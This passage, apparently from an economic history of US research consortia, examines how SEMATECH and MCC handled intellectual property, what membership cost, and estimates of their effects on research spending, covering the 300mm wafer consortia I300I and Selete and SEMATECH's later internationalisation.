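The second finding is the most useful for anyone designing a consortium. Suppose an engineer knows how her company fixed a fault that was ruining wafers. If she expects an equally valuable secret from the listener in return, she will often say nothing, because the listener may not have one. If she expects that somebody in the group will help her at some point, she can speak first. People who work together for two years have time to develop that expectation, unlike visitors who come for an afternoon.

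The study cannot show how much of SEMATECH's success came from generous habits. It covers one consortium, and trust grew in the same years that SEMATECH shifted its focus from members' own manufacturing processes to suppliers' equipment, which left members with less to hide. The habits and the less sensitive subject probably reinforced each other, so founders would be unwise to count on the habits alone.

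### Keeping results from outsiders

SEMATECH also had to stop its results from reaching foreign competitors too quickly. It gave proprietary information only to employees who needed it, encrypted its online data and made outside advisers sign non-disclosure statements. A poster in its headquarters warned that "Loose Lips Sink Chips". Members could use the technology in a foreign factory only if Americans owned at least 51% of it.

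SEMATECH's by-laws also limited what members could learn about one another by prohibiting the consortium from considering how individual members developed, marketed or priced their chips. This reduced the antitrust risk and made clear to assignees which subjects to avoid.

These precautions hindered transfer to some extent, because restricting who may see a result also reduces the number of people who might think of a use for it. SEMATECH could tolerate them partly because its assignees already had access and could recognise what their own companies needed.

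The rules became more complicated when SEMATECH admitted foreign companies to its international subsidiary in 1998. Some officials in Washington worried that research paid for by American taxpayers would benefit foreign chip makers. According to Ham and colleagues, the new members needed written permission to use unpublished technical data that SEMATECH had produced with federal money. They also needed written approval to use its patented inventions, and had no guarantee of a licence. A consortium that may later admit new kinds of members would therefore benefit from recording who paid for each result from the start.

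### Protecting the suppliers

Working on equipment made cooperation easier for the chip makers but riskier for their suppliers. Two companies that sold competing machines might now test them in the same clean room. An engineer told Ham and colleagues that minor adjustments to a machine were some of the most valuable intellectual property in the equipment business. A rival who knew what to look for might benefit just from seeing the right setting.

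SEMATECH responded by moving most of its equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites, and generally let the suppliers own the resulting intellectual property. Two later consortia, which both helped the industry change to larger wafers, handled the problem differently. SEMATECH organised the first, the International 300mm Initiative (I300I), in 1995, and ten Japanese chip makers founded the second, Selete, in 1996.

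| | SEMATECH | I300I | Selete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on machines | Helped suppliers develop and improve them | Only tested them | Tested them and helped develop them |
| Main location | Suppliers' sites | Suppliers' sites and a rented clean room | Its own clean room |
| Owner of new intellectual property | Generally the supplier | The supplier | Usually Selete and the supplier jointly |

Selete's central laboratory had a technical advantage because its engineers could test how a machine performed in combination with other manufacturing steps, whereas I300I mostly demonstrated one step at a time. But at least one large American equipment company feared that Japanese competitors would see its technology, and it held back its most important machine until Selete added safeguards. Selete put up temporary barriers between similar machines and began testing some equipment at suppliers' sites.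 Its chief operating officer, Hiroyoshi Komiya, said he knew of no supplier that had been reluctant to take part. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the American executive spoke anonymously, but Selete probably put up the barriers because someone had asked about confidentiality.

I300I relied on assignees even more than SEMATECH did. They filled about 90% of its technical posts, which suited a project whose main product was information about which machines worked.

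### Why SEMATECH cared less about patents

SEMATECH obtained 89 patents between 1989 and 1996 on research it had conducted or funded. That is only about 11 a year for an organisation with such a large budget, so patents were never its main product. Under the original rules, members could use its patented technology freely, and SEMATECH could later license it to others.

Ham and colleagues found that by 1998 SEMATECH was putting less emphasis on owning intellectual property from its projects with suppliers. This makes sense because its member chip makers benefited from installing more reliable machines, which they could buy whoever held the patents. Suppliers needed the patents more, since they usually paid most of the development cost and would have been reluctant to bring their best designs to a project if their customers would own the improvements.

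Members wanted early access more than ownership. Mayer notes that chip makers saw even a six-month production lead as substantial, so the right to order an improved machine first could be worth paying for.

### What the arrangements cost

The biggest drawback of SEMATECH's approach was that member companies had to do without some of their best engineers. A company that lent a leading engineer was reimbursed for the salary but had to manage without that engineer for two years, and could lose them for good. Spencer said companies that did not reward returning assignees with a promotion, a bonus or some other recognition tended to lose their best people to competitors, who knew who they were.

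Early figures suggest that this was a real risk. By the end of June 1989, 41 assignees had left SEMATECH. Seventeen of them were on temporary assignments or belonged to the start-up team in California and had never intended to move to Texas. Of the other 24, twelve had returned to their companies after completing their terms, four had gone back early, and eight had retired or resigned from the companies that lent them. These numbers are small, the eight include retirements, and GAO warned that it was too early to judge the programme.

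Later evidence was more encouraging. GAO interviewed 19 assignees who had returned to their companies by May 1991. Almost all said they would accept the assignment again, and 13 considered it valuable or very valuable for their careers. But the interviews left out anyone who had used the experience to get a better job elsewhere.

SEMATECH also gave up some control over its results. Once suppliers owned the improvements and worked on them at their own sites, they could sell better machines to companies that had paid no dues, including Japanese ones. The members accepted this when they gave up their one-year exclusive rights, because they needed the American suppliers, which had to sell worldwide to survive.

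## Measuring whether a consortium worked

Judging a consortium means estimating what would have happened without it. A member company could count the machines it bought because of SEMATECH, but it could not observe what it would have bought or discovered if SEMATECH had never existed. Economists have tried to estimate this by studying the industry's recovery, members' research spending, individual projects and share prices. The evidence on MCC consists mainly of its members' opinions and what became of its inventions.

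### The recovery of the 1990s

American chip makers regained the lead in the world market in the early 1990s. CSIS attributes this "dramatic turnaround" to SEMATECH and to federal trade measures. The dates fit, since SEMATECH opened in 1988, but at least four other changes helped American companies or hurt Japanese ones at about the same time.

The United States and Japan signed a chip agreement in 1986. Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, write that the agreement weakened foreign competition. It came too late for most American DRAM makers, which had already left that market, but it could still help companies that made other chips.

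The dollar also fell, from about 240 yen in 1985 to under 130 in 1988. An American chip priced at $10 therefore cost a Japanese customer about 2,400 yen in 1985 and less than 1,300 three years later. Analysts usually measure market share in dollars, so the stronger yen also made the same Japanese sales look larger. Part of the apparent decline in America's share in the late 1980s came from this conversion.

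South Korean companies meanwhile expanded in DRAM, with what the National Research Council calls generous state-supported financing. If Japan had 50% of the world chip market and the United States 40%, and Korean companies took 12 points from Japan, the United States would lead by 40% to 38% without gaining any share. Korean competition can therefore help explain why American companies overtook Japanese ones, but not why the American share rose.

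The move to microprocessors explains more of that rise. American companies led in these chips, and demand for them grew with the personal computer. Microprocessors made up 29% of American chip shipments in 1995 and more than 46% in 2004 (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). DRAM accounted for only about 11% in 2004. SEMATECH did not design microprocessors, although better manufacturing made them cheaper.

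Flamm estimates that the price of a microprocessor of given quality fell by about 62% a year in the late 1990s. Roughly half of the decline came from lower manufacturing costs, and the rest from better designs and other causes. The industry's move to two-year technology generations produced between a sixth and a third of the manufacturing half, or between a twelfth and a sixth of the whole decline. SEMATECH and the industry roadmap account for only part of that. The calculation leaves out one other benefit of smaller circuits, which is that they tend to run faster.

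The industry's profits recovered too early for SEMATECH to have been the main cause. In Irwin and Klenow's data, chip companies' return on assets began to climb in 1988, but SEMATECH did not complete its first chips until March 1989. Research usually takes at least a year to raise productivity. SEMATECH could have saved its members money sooner by sparing them duplicate experiments, but not enough to produce a recovery of that size.

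Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, notes that many people credit the industry's recovery partly to changes in demand and its move into custom chips. The National Research Council considers SEMATECH's contribution significant, but describes it as one of several public policies that helped. That is a reasonable reading, though nobody has worked out how much each factor contributed.

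Factory performance would be a closer test than market share, because SEMATECH set out to improve manufacturing. The National Academies' *Panel 1* reports some figures from American companies' comparisons with their rivals. American factories got 80 to 90% of their wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese factories got 98%. Japanese companies also produced roughly twice as much per hour of direct labour. The same figures, collected every year for members and non-members, would have shown whether SEMATECH's members closed the gap faster.

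### What joint research should do to members' spending

Economists who study SEMATECH have concentrated on research spending, which companies report every year. Flamm and Wang use a short formula to show what a consortium should change:

unit cost = c(x + βS)

The company spends x on its own research, and all the members together put S into the consortium. The parameter β is the value to the company of a dollar in the consortium's budget relative to a dollar of its own research, so β is 0.5 if the consortium's dollar is half as useful. The company's effective research is x + βS, and the function c gives the cost of making one chip at that level of effective research. The cost falls as effective research rises, but each extra dollar lowers it a little less than the one before.

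A company that already has the amount of effective research it wants has no reason to change that amount when it joins. It now receives βS from the consortium, so it can cut its own spending by βS and have the same knowledge.

Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million a year on research. They set up a consortium with a budget of $50 million and pay $5 million each. The table shows what they then spend if every company keeps its effective research at $100 million.

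| Value of a consortium dollar (β) | Each company's own research | Dues | Each company's total | All ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $5 million | $55 million | $550 million |
| 0.3 | $85 million | $5 million | $90 million | $900 million |
| 0.1 | $95 million | $5 million | $100 million | $1,000 million |

Suppose ten companies split a consortium's budget equally, and each shared dollar lets every company spend β dollars less on its own research. When β is 1, a shared dollar replaces ten private dollars, so the industry spends nine dollars less. With N members, the saving is N − 1 dollars. When β is 0.1, the ten companies save nothing, because each one's dues equal the research spending it avoids. A company therefore gains from joining only if β is greater than 1/N, or 1/(2N) if matching funds cover half the budget.

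A fall in research spending can therefore be a sign of success. But spending would also fall if members were neglecting research, so an evaluator needs evidence that they were still learning as much as before.

### Sharing, commitment and the case for a subsidy

Irwin and Klenow call the idea that SEMATECH's members pool results and so spend less the sharing hypothesis.

Their alternative, the commitment hypothesis, is that companies neglect research that rivals can easily copy, and SEMATECH's dues oblige them to pay for more of it. If the members cut nothing else, their total spending rises by the amount of their dues, so the increase could be at most about 1% of sales, or $100 million a year for all the members together.

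Irwin and Klenow think only one of the two hypotheses justifies a subsidy. If members join to save money, they have every reason to pay for the consortium themselves. If the consortium commits them to research that mostly benefits others, each would rather let its rivals pay, and government money may be necessary to get them to join.

Flamm and Wang think this distinction is too sharp. Companies can commit to joint research and still spend less. When rivals learn little from one another, much of the profit from one company's research comes from taking customers from the others. Companies that plan their research together take each other's losses into account and may agree to do less. So lower spending doesn't prove that members were only sharing.

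A subsidy might make sense even if nobody could copy an invention. Flamm and Wang cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 point that an inventor usually cannot charge every customer the full value of an invention. Customers keep some of the benefit, so society may want more research than companies choose to fund. However, companies racing for the same patent may spend too much on research.

Shared research can even lead members to do more research of their own. Suppose each of two companies must spend $30 million on preliminary work before it can spend $40 million on its own product, which would earn $60 million. Working alone, each would spend $70 million to earn $60 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $55 million and makes a $5 million profit. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $110 million, although they are only sharing results.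 In economists' terms, the joint and private research are complements, whereas the formula treats them as substitutes. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that their predictions depend on this assumption.

Finally, if a consortium makes its members more profitable, new companies may enter the industry and do their own research. Total research would then fall by less than the formula predicts.

Flamm and Wang make the stronger argument. A change in research spending can show whether members spent more or less than expected, but it doesn't measure how much other people gained, and whether the public should have paid depends on that gain.

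### The first estimate of SEMATECH's effect

Irwin and Klenow examined the accounts of 71 American companies from 1971 to 1993. Six had been members of SEMATECH: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The other eight founding members, including IBM and Motorola, were missing because chips were not their main business.

After 1988, average research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales among members and from 7.4% to 11.3% among non-members. The increase was three percentage points smaller for members. But this comparison could mislead, because many non-members were new companies, which tend to spend heavily on research before they have much to sell.

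Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company's research spending with its own usual level, adjusting for the company's age, its spending in the previous year and industry-wide events. In the estimate that gives larger companies more weight, membership reduced research spending by about 1.5% of sales. A company that would otherwise have spent 12% of its sales on research would have spent about 10.5%.

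They rounded the effect to 1.4% and applied it to the 1991 sales of the six members in their data, which totaled $20.7 billion. This gave their best-known result, a saving of about $300 million a year. That is three times the federal government's annual contribution, even though it leaves out the eight members missing from the data. If the six companies were getting the same knowledge for less money, SEMATECH was an efficient way to do research.

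The study does not establish that they were. It measured what companies spent, not what they learned. The ratio of research spending to sales can also fall because sales have risen, as Intel's did when its microprocessors succeeded. Irwin and Klenow repeated the calculation without Intel and got similar results, which makes that explanation less likely. They also asked all fourteen current and former members, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had allowed them to spend less.

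Their other results were less informative. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales relative to non-members'. This is several times the estimated saving on research, so something else was probably also raising members' profits. They found no clear effect on investment in plant and equipment, and productivity varied too much from year to year to show one. Because they compared members with non-members, they would also have missed any benefit that both groups received.

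### What happened when others checked the numbers

Flamm and Wang obtained part of the original data and found serious problems. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and they could not reproduce many of the other figures. The estimate that gave every company equal weight was published as a fall of 1.04% of sales, but they calculated a fall of only 0.01%. The weighted estimate was still about 1.5%.

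The comparison group was also a poor match. All six members were large chip makers with many products, but eleven of the 71 companies made only simple components such as single transistors, and another twelve made neither chips nor chip components. Flamm and Wang sorted the companies by type, added 46 more and extended the data to 1998. The table shows some of their results as changes in research spending, in percentage points of sales.

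| Companies compared | Equal weight | Larger companies weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Original 71, to 1993, as published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
| Original 71, to 1993, recalculated | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Large, varied chip makers only, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Large, varied chip makers only, to 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |
| All chip makers and chip designers, to 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

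The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure uncertainty. As a rough guide, the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. That range is a fall of 0.5 to 2.6 points for the recalculated weighted figure, and anywhere from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 1.1 points for the equal-weight figure next to it.

The weighted estimates all show lower spending, which is the best evidence for a saving. But their size depends heavily on which companies and years are included, and one of the equal-weight estimates shows an increase. Flamm and Wang also tried a method that removes a known bias in such estimates. The results still mostly showed lower spending, but were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

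More data did not narrow the range, perhaps because SEMATECH's work had changed so much that a single average made little sense. In estimates that allowed the effect to vary over time, it was largest in 1998, after SEMATECH's federal subsidy had ended. The paper's speculative explanation is that members could hold back their spending that year while other companies spent heavily to catch up.

They also looked at suppliers, since SEMATECH had spent much of its money on equipment. Suppliers that belonged to SEMI/SEMATECH generally appeared to spend slightly more on research, but the estimates were again too uncertain to rule out no effect or a reduction.

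Flamm and Wang conclude cautiously that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The National Research Council cites their work as evidence that SEMATECH raised members' effective research, but their results don't show this because they never measured effective research. In the model, effective research could stay the same or rise when spending falls, but only if the consortium's work replaces what members would have done.

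### Returns on projects

Another approach is to estimate what a consortium's projects were worth to the companies that paid for them. The economists Link, Teece and Finan calculated members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. For example, a project that costs $10 million and saves its members $12 million one year later has a return of 20%.

This approach suits SEMATECH fairly well. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. Many of the early benefits should therefore have been visible by 1993.

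The figures were hard to get because members had never consistently tracked what they gained from SEMATECH. Some gave estimates from memory or judgement, and others declined to guess. Flamm and Wang explain that the study counted a benefit as zero if a company would not put a number on it. Suppose five companies each gain $3 million from a $10 million project, but only two report it. The study would show $6 million of benefits and an apparent loss, even though the members gained $15 million.

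This probably made the calculated return too low, as Link, Teece and Finan themselves pointed out. The method could also have made it too high, because completed projects are more likely to have succeeded than those SEMATECH abandoned, and a company may credit a project with an improvement it would soon have made anyway. The study left out benefits to non-members and customers, so it is little help in judging whether the public got value for its subsidy.

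Studies that quantify what members gain from a consortium are rare. Link and Finan (1997) report in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that consortium managers and member companies considered such studies too cumbersome and not rigorous enough to be worth doing. Memories fade and staff move on, so a consortium that does not ask its members about benefits as they arise will struggle to reconstruct them later.

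### What investors thought

John Horrigan, in a 1996 doctoral dissertation, used share prices to avoid relying on companies' own estimates. His method, called an event study, compares a share's movement after an announcement with its normal movement. If a company's shares usually rise 1% when the market rises 1%, but rise 3% with the same market rise on the day of an announcement, he would attribute the extra 2% to the news.

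According to Flamm and Wang's summary of his results, SEMATECH's technical announcements had a strong positive effect on the share prices of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They had little effect on members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Some non-members' shares also seemed to rise, which would fit SEMATECH's research spilling over to the rest of the industry.

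The pattern is puzzling because SEMATECH was a tiny part of the business of companies like IBM. A gain of $50 million is only 0.1% of the value of a company worth $50 billion, and its shares can move more than that on an ordinary day. Members could also have known about a technical result months before SEMATECH announced it, so some of the result's value might already have been in their share prices.

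Even a real increase in share prices would not prove that the research was useful. *Arms Race or Détente*, a study of alliances between companies, points out that investors may also welcome an alliance because they expect it to reduce competition. Shares in the partners and their rivals could then rise together, as they would if the rivals were benefiting from research spillovers. SEMATECH's rules against discussing prices and products made this less likely, but share prices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

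### Savings claimed by companies

Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, according to a 1992 press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. At about $17 million a year, Intel would have paid $68 million over four years, so even the lower savings figure would be nearly three times that.

This is Intel's own claim, and it depends on what the company thinks would have happened without SEMATECH. Intel was also improving its factories on its own, and some of that work would have raised yields anyway. Members that wanted federal money to continue had a reason to report large savings. The claim is still more useful than general praise because Intel said where the savings came from, and someone with access to its records could have checked.

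SEMATECH later made similar claims about itself. Its strategist Randy Goodall told a conference that members had received a 540% annual return and $2 billion in value over five years, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. If a 540% return means $5.40 in value for every dollar invested, members were investing about $74 million a year. Flamm's figures suggest that SEMATECH's whole budget was then about $140 million a year, so the return seems to be based on only part of the money spent.

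### What the government received

The Department of Defense was SEMATECH's largest single contributor. Benzmiller interviewed people involved in SEMATECH, including its former chief executive William Spencer, and concluded that the government received no tangible return on its investment. Defence officials had repeatedly asked for research on custom chips and advanced lithography, but the companies controlled the agenda and had other priorities. Benzmiller also found that DARPA contributed to SEMATECH's commercial success.

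The National Research Council reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It holds that the department wanted a strong American industry that could supply advanced chips cheaply, and had one throughout the 1990s. The disagreement is largely about which goal to count. The Defense Science Board had asked for a healthy domestic industry, and by that standard the outcome was good, although SEMATECH was only one of its causes. But the department got little technology developed specifically for the military. A government that wants both should write both into the agreement, since achieving one does not produce the other.

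### Judging MCC

No study of MCC is comparable to those of SEMATECH. MCC's members paid for different programmes, so their research spending would have been difficult to compare, and an estimate of the average effect of membership would have combined several kinds of research.

MCC was also small compared with its members. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) puts its budget at about $55 million a year. If ten companies together spent $5 billion a year on research, MCC's budget would equal only about 1% of that, and ordinary year-to-year changes in their spending would hide it. Some of MCC's projects also had no clear end date. Ten years into Cyc, Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* could say only that the project might be an utter waste of time or change the world.

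SEMATECH had to satisfy federal auditors every year, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the auditors' reports. MCC took no government research money in its early years, so Congress had no comparable reason to have it audited. MCC's members also treated its research as proprietary and did not want publicity.

In November 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs* listed the consortium's results so far. Members had received graphics technology and tools for organising large collections of knowledge. The database programme was only starting to build a prototype, and the parallel-processing programme had sent members reports on its ideas but no technology yet. This was reasonable progress for long-range research after about three years, but it gave members little to use.

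The later record is mixed, with successes in packaging and a failure in chip-design tools. Nobody has published an estimate of what the successful projects saved, and without one, a list of adopted tools cannot show whether the tools were worth more than they cost.

Spin-offs are easier to measure but can be a misleading sign of success. Evolutionary Technologies, an MCC spin-off that sold database software, had second-year sales of about $7 million, or about an eighth of MCC's annual budget. Those sales suggest that MCC's researchers could produce something customers would buy, but they don't measure profit, and a spin-off's success did little for members that wanted technology for their own products.

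The members' verdicts were mostly unfavourable. Honeywell made the harshest complaint, that it had spent more than $16 million for nothing. NCR made better use of MCC than most members, but Roy Kuntz, a former NCR official, thought the consortium had started with "almost an unfocused approach". These opinions deserve some weight, since the companies knew what they had received. But Texas Monthly found that members often failed to use good research, and a dissatisfied member had an interest in blaming MCC. According to Tech Monitor, even MCC's management decided in 1990 that it had good technology but was not producing enough financial return for the members.

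Payments from companies are another rough measure. MCC's revenue fell from $70 million a year at its peak to about $40 million. By then government supplied almost 40% of its budget, which left about $24 million from private sources. If nearly all of the peak revenue was private, private payments had fallen by about two thirds.

MCC still attracted new members. Intel and the Central Intelligence Agency became associate members in 1997, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), and a later notice (Federal Register, 1999) lists Texas Instruments as a new shareholder. But associates paid much less than companies that funded research programmes, so the number of members is poor evidence of how much companies valued MCC.

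MCC may have been a good investment for Austin even if it disappointed the companies that owned it. Mark White, who was governor of Texas when MCC chose Austin, told Texas Monthly that the publicity alone had been worth everything the state spent. White had helped recruit MCC and was defending his own decision, but MCC did draw national attention to Austin, which later attracted SEMATECH and several chip makers.

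### Members that kept paying

The strongest simple evidence for SEMATECH is that its members kept paying after the federal subsidy ended in 1996. Flamm and Wang report that members then contributed more than before, and they consider it certain only that a substantial number of members must have thought SEMATECH was worth the cost. Continued payment is better evidence of this than a survey answer or a press statement because it cost the members money.

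It is also a harder test than it may appear, because the loss of matching funds doubled the price of SEMATECH's research to its members. If eleven equal members share the whole cost, each pays about 9 cents of every dollar SEMATECH spends, compared with about 4.5 cents when the government was paying half. Each must therefore expect to get at least twice as much value from that dollar as before to justify its share.

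But 9 cents is a low threshold for any one company, and the payments do not show how far the value exceeded it. The payments also came only from companies that stayed. Three members had left by 1993, so any count of renewals omits their view of SEMATECH. Some of those that remained may have valued early access to equipment or influence over the industry roadmap more than the research.

The dues that members paid after the federal subsidy ended in 1996 do not show that the subsidy was a good use of public money. By then SEMATECH had a working organisation, trained staff and better relations with suppliers, all of which taxpayers had helped to pay for. A company deciding whether to renew its membership had to weigh only its future dues and benefits, not what the first eight years had cost.

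## Keeping members once the money or the threat goes

SEMATECH survived for nineteen years after its federal subsidy ended in 1996. MCC started without a subsidy, and its board voted to dissolve it in 2000. SEMATECH began partly because, as the National Academies note, no single company could develop the manufacturing technology it needed. The Japanese threat had faded by the mid-1990s, but that technology kept getting more expensive, so chip makers still had a reason to share the cost.

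### The first companies to leave SEMATECH

LSI Logic, Micron Technology and Harris left SEMATECH in 1992 and 1993. Flamm and Wang put all three departures in 1992, while Ham and colleagues spread them over both years. The dates probably differ because members had to give notice, so a departure can be dated from the company's announcement or from the end of its membership. In July 1992, GAO (1992) reported that Micron had recently announced plans to withdraw. SEMATECH was originally planned to run for five years, until 1992, so that year was a natural time for members to reconsider.

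LSI Logic, Micron and Harris all left SEMATECH. LSI Logic and Micron had objected to its shift from manufacturing processes to suppliers' equipment. Harris's reasons are less well documented, and Flamm and Wang say only that the three left "for a variety of reasons". The shift had given most members something they could share, but it also removed the work some had joined for.

Micron's later history fits this explanation. It returned in 2007, but only to a SEMATECH programme on reducing manufacturing costs. Semiconductor Digest quoted a spokesperson as calling the programme's goals "better aligned for our business needs". Micron withdrew again in 2013, according to a Department of Justice notice.

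The departures made membership more expensive for the remaining companies. To raise $100 million a year, eleven companies would have to pay an average of about $9.1 million each, compared with $7.1 million for fourteen.

### The end of the federal subsidy

Congress funded SEMATECH for nine years, four more than planned. By the end, the government had contributed roughly $850 million and the members slightly more. GAO noted in 1992 that the government had never set criteria for deciding when to stop funding, and recommended that any future consortium have them. Without such criteria, members could not plan for the end of federal funding, and Congress had no agreed way to tell whether SEMATECH still needed it.

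Flamm and Wang say the subsidy ended by mutual agreement. American chip makers and their suppliers were doing better, and Congress had become more sceptical of programmes that helped particular industries. Ham and colleagues give the following budgets:

| Years | Average annual budget | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–94 | $200 million | half |
| 1995–96 | $180 million | half |
| 1997–98 | $160 million | none |

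Dunn puts the budget just before SEMATECH expanded in 1998 lower, at $125 million. Even on that figure, ten members were paying an average of $12.5 million each, well above the original average. SEMATECH made up for the lost subsidy by cutting its programme and finding more companies to pay for it.

### Two consortia for one larger wafer

The move to larger silicon wafers was the first project on which SEMATECH worked with foreign chip makers as members. A wafer 300 millimetres across holds about 2.6 times as many chips of a given size as a 200-millimetre wafer, because it has more than twice the area and wastes less space at the edge. But chip makers needed new versions of almost all their machines, and factories had to automate more of the work because the wafers were so large and fragile.

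Ham and colleagues report that developing the equipment would probably cost more than $10 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for 200-millimetre equipment. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and regretted the cost, so no company wanted to lead this one.

Thirteen companies founded I300I, SEMATECH's subsidiary for testing new chipmaking machines, in late 1995. Ten Japanese companies founded Selete a few months later. Together, the companies in the two groups made most of the world's chips.

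| | I300I | Selete |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | AMD, IBM, Intel, Lucent, Motorola and Texas Instruments (US); Philips, Siemens and STMicroelectronics (Europe); Hyundai, LG Semicon and Samsung (South Korea); TSMC (Taiwan) | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi, NEC, Oki, Sanyo, Sharp, Sony and Toshiba |
| Average annual budget | $24 million | $56 million |
| Average per founding member | about $1.8 million | $5.6 million |
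| Longest test of a machine | 6 months | 9 months |
| Who paid for test wafers | Suppliers paid 80% | Selete paid for all of them |
| Who improved the machines | Suppliers | Selete and the suppliers |

A reliability test could use 1,000 wafers at about $1,000 each. For the wafers alone, a supplier would pay about $800,000 at I300I and nothing at Selete.

SEMATECH had invited the Japanese companies to join I300I. In July 1995 the head of their joint research institute declined, citing the distance to Austin, the language barrier and different manufacturing philosophies. Some leading Japanese companies, he wrote, still believed they needed unique production equipment to make their products stand out. If so, they had less reason than American companies to share work on equipment. A SEMATECH executive thought Congress might have stopped the whole initiative if Japanese companies had joined.

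Selete's founders also had more reason to spend heavily. Japanese chip makers were losing the market for standard memory chips to South Korean and Taiwanese competitors, much as American companies had lost it to Japan a decade earlier. The founders asked their government to fund Selete's wafer work along with research on more advanced manufacturing. MITI paid only for the advanced research, through a separate consortium called ASET, which received $100 million in its first year. General budget cuts reduced this to $20 million in 1997, and an economic stimulus package raised it to more than $70 million in 1998. Selete's members paid for their own wafer work, so these funding changes did not affect it directly.

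I300I and Selete cooperated well on standards. Suppliers of 200-millimetre equipment had used ten different systems for carrying wafers between machines, but the members of the two consortia agreed to accept only two for 300-millimetre equipment. Joint testing was harder. Each consortium ran its own long reliability tests on machines, which cost about $1 million each, and they needed two years of discussion to agree on a single shared test. They first ran it in early 1998.

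### The suppliers that kept to the timetable

In November 1997, chip makers expected to have seven trial production lines for 300-millimetre wafers running in 1998, and the first high-volume factories in 2000. By the autumn of 1998 no trial line was running, and they had put off high-volume production until 2002.

Some of the delay was technical, because suppliers had not finished the machines for every manufacturing step and one missing machine could hold up a whole factory. Texas Instruments had built a new fab that stood empty while the company waited for a complete set. Chip makers were also shrinking their circuits faster than expected, so they could fit more chips on the 200-millimetre wafers they already used. Then chip sales slumped in 1997, and the Asian financial crisis made it harder for companies in the region to invest.

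The delay did the most harm to the suppliers that had kept most closely to the timetable. They had spent $25 million or more on each machine and now had little prospect of selling many before 2002. If a supplier borrowed $25 million at 10% a year for a machine it expected to sell from 2000, a two-year delay would add more than $5 million to what it had to earn from the machine. A competitor that had ignored the timetable could start later, when it would know more about what customers wanted.

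I300I's members lost relatively little because they had left nearly all the development costs to suppliers, while Selete's members had to keep paying for a clean room full of equipment that nobody yet needed. Ham and colleagues conclude that an industry-wide plan can increase risk by concentrating everyone's investment on the same forecast. If the chip makers had planned separately, some would probably have moved early and others late, so suppliers would have had at least a few customers at each stage.

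A shared timetable was still useful, since no factory could open without all its machines. But suppliers paid for a wrong forecast. When IBM and Intel led earlier changes of wafer size, they had guaranteed to buy machines that worked. I300I's members set the schedule together, but the consortium gave suppliers no such guarantee, and it responded to the delay by holding meetings with them. The members could have offered to pay any supplier that finished on time but received no orders. This would have given the members a direct interest in forecasting realistically.

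The industry did eventually change to 300-millimetre wafers, and in its annual report for 2000 International SEMATECH described chip makers as just entering that era. Some of them later proposed moving to 450-millimetre wafers. Equipment suppliers were reluctant, partly because of what the previous change had cost them, and the industry gave up the idea.

### SEMATECH becomes an international body

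I300I gave SEMATECH experience of working with foreign members. By July 1997, SEMATECH's president, Mark Melliar-Smith, was planning to admit foreign companies to SEMATECH itself, and the likely candidates were the seven in I300I, according to Solid State Technology's *SEMATECH COO hopes to go global soon* (1997).

Five of the seven (Hyundai, Philips, Siemens, STMicroelectronics and TSMC) joined a new subsidiary, International SEMATECH, in April 1998. Samsung and LG Semicon had left I300I a few months earlier. I300I's general manager, Frank Robertson, told Dunn that both would have stayed if not for their financial difficulties. Dunn estimated the average cost of membership at about $5.3 million a year. That was a small sum for a company of Samsung's size, but long-term research is easy to cut in a crisis, and Samsung could keep its link with Selete, whose wafer programme it had joined as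 a client in 1997.

SEMATECH did not invite Japanese companies to join the new subsidiary. Melliar-Smith said he did not intend to divide the world into two camps, but noted that the foreign companies that joined tended to buy American equipment. SEMATECH could therefore accept their money and still support American suppliers. Japanese chip makers mostly bought from Japanese suppliers, so including them would have changed SEMATECH's purpose more.

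In late 1998 Motorola, which was paying $20 million a year and had 20 people working at SEMATECH, gave the required two years' notice that it would leave unless the research better suited its interests. Tech Monitor reported that Motorola blamed SEMATECH's new members for the change in priorities. Conexant and Lucent had also expressed doubts, but SEMATECH had persuaded them to stay.

The notice period gave SEMATECH time to negotiate, and Motorola was still a member in 2003. A company that pays a seventh of the budget can put considerable pressure on a consortium by giving notice, even if it doesn't intend to leave. In 2000 SEMATECH narrowed its work to six problems from the industry roadmap, including new lithography and the cost of masks. At the time it had thirteen members from three continents and made decisions by consensus. The members had helped write the roadmap, and they probably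 found it easier to agree on a short list of problems from it than on a broader programme.

### Albany and the end of SEMATECH

STMicroelectronics and Hynix, the former Hyundai chip business, left SEMATECH at the end of 2002. They were thought to have contributed at least $20 million of that year's $140 million budget, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Two firms leave International SEMATECH* (2003). SEMATECH still expected to have more than $150 million to spend in 2003, because it was sharing in research in Albany, New York, and elsewhere that had other funding.

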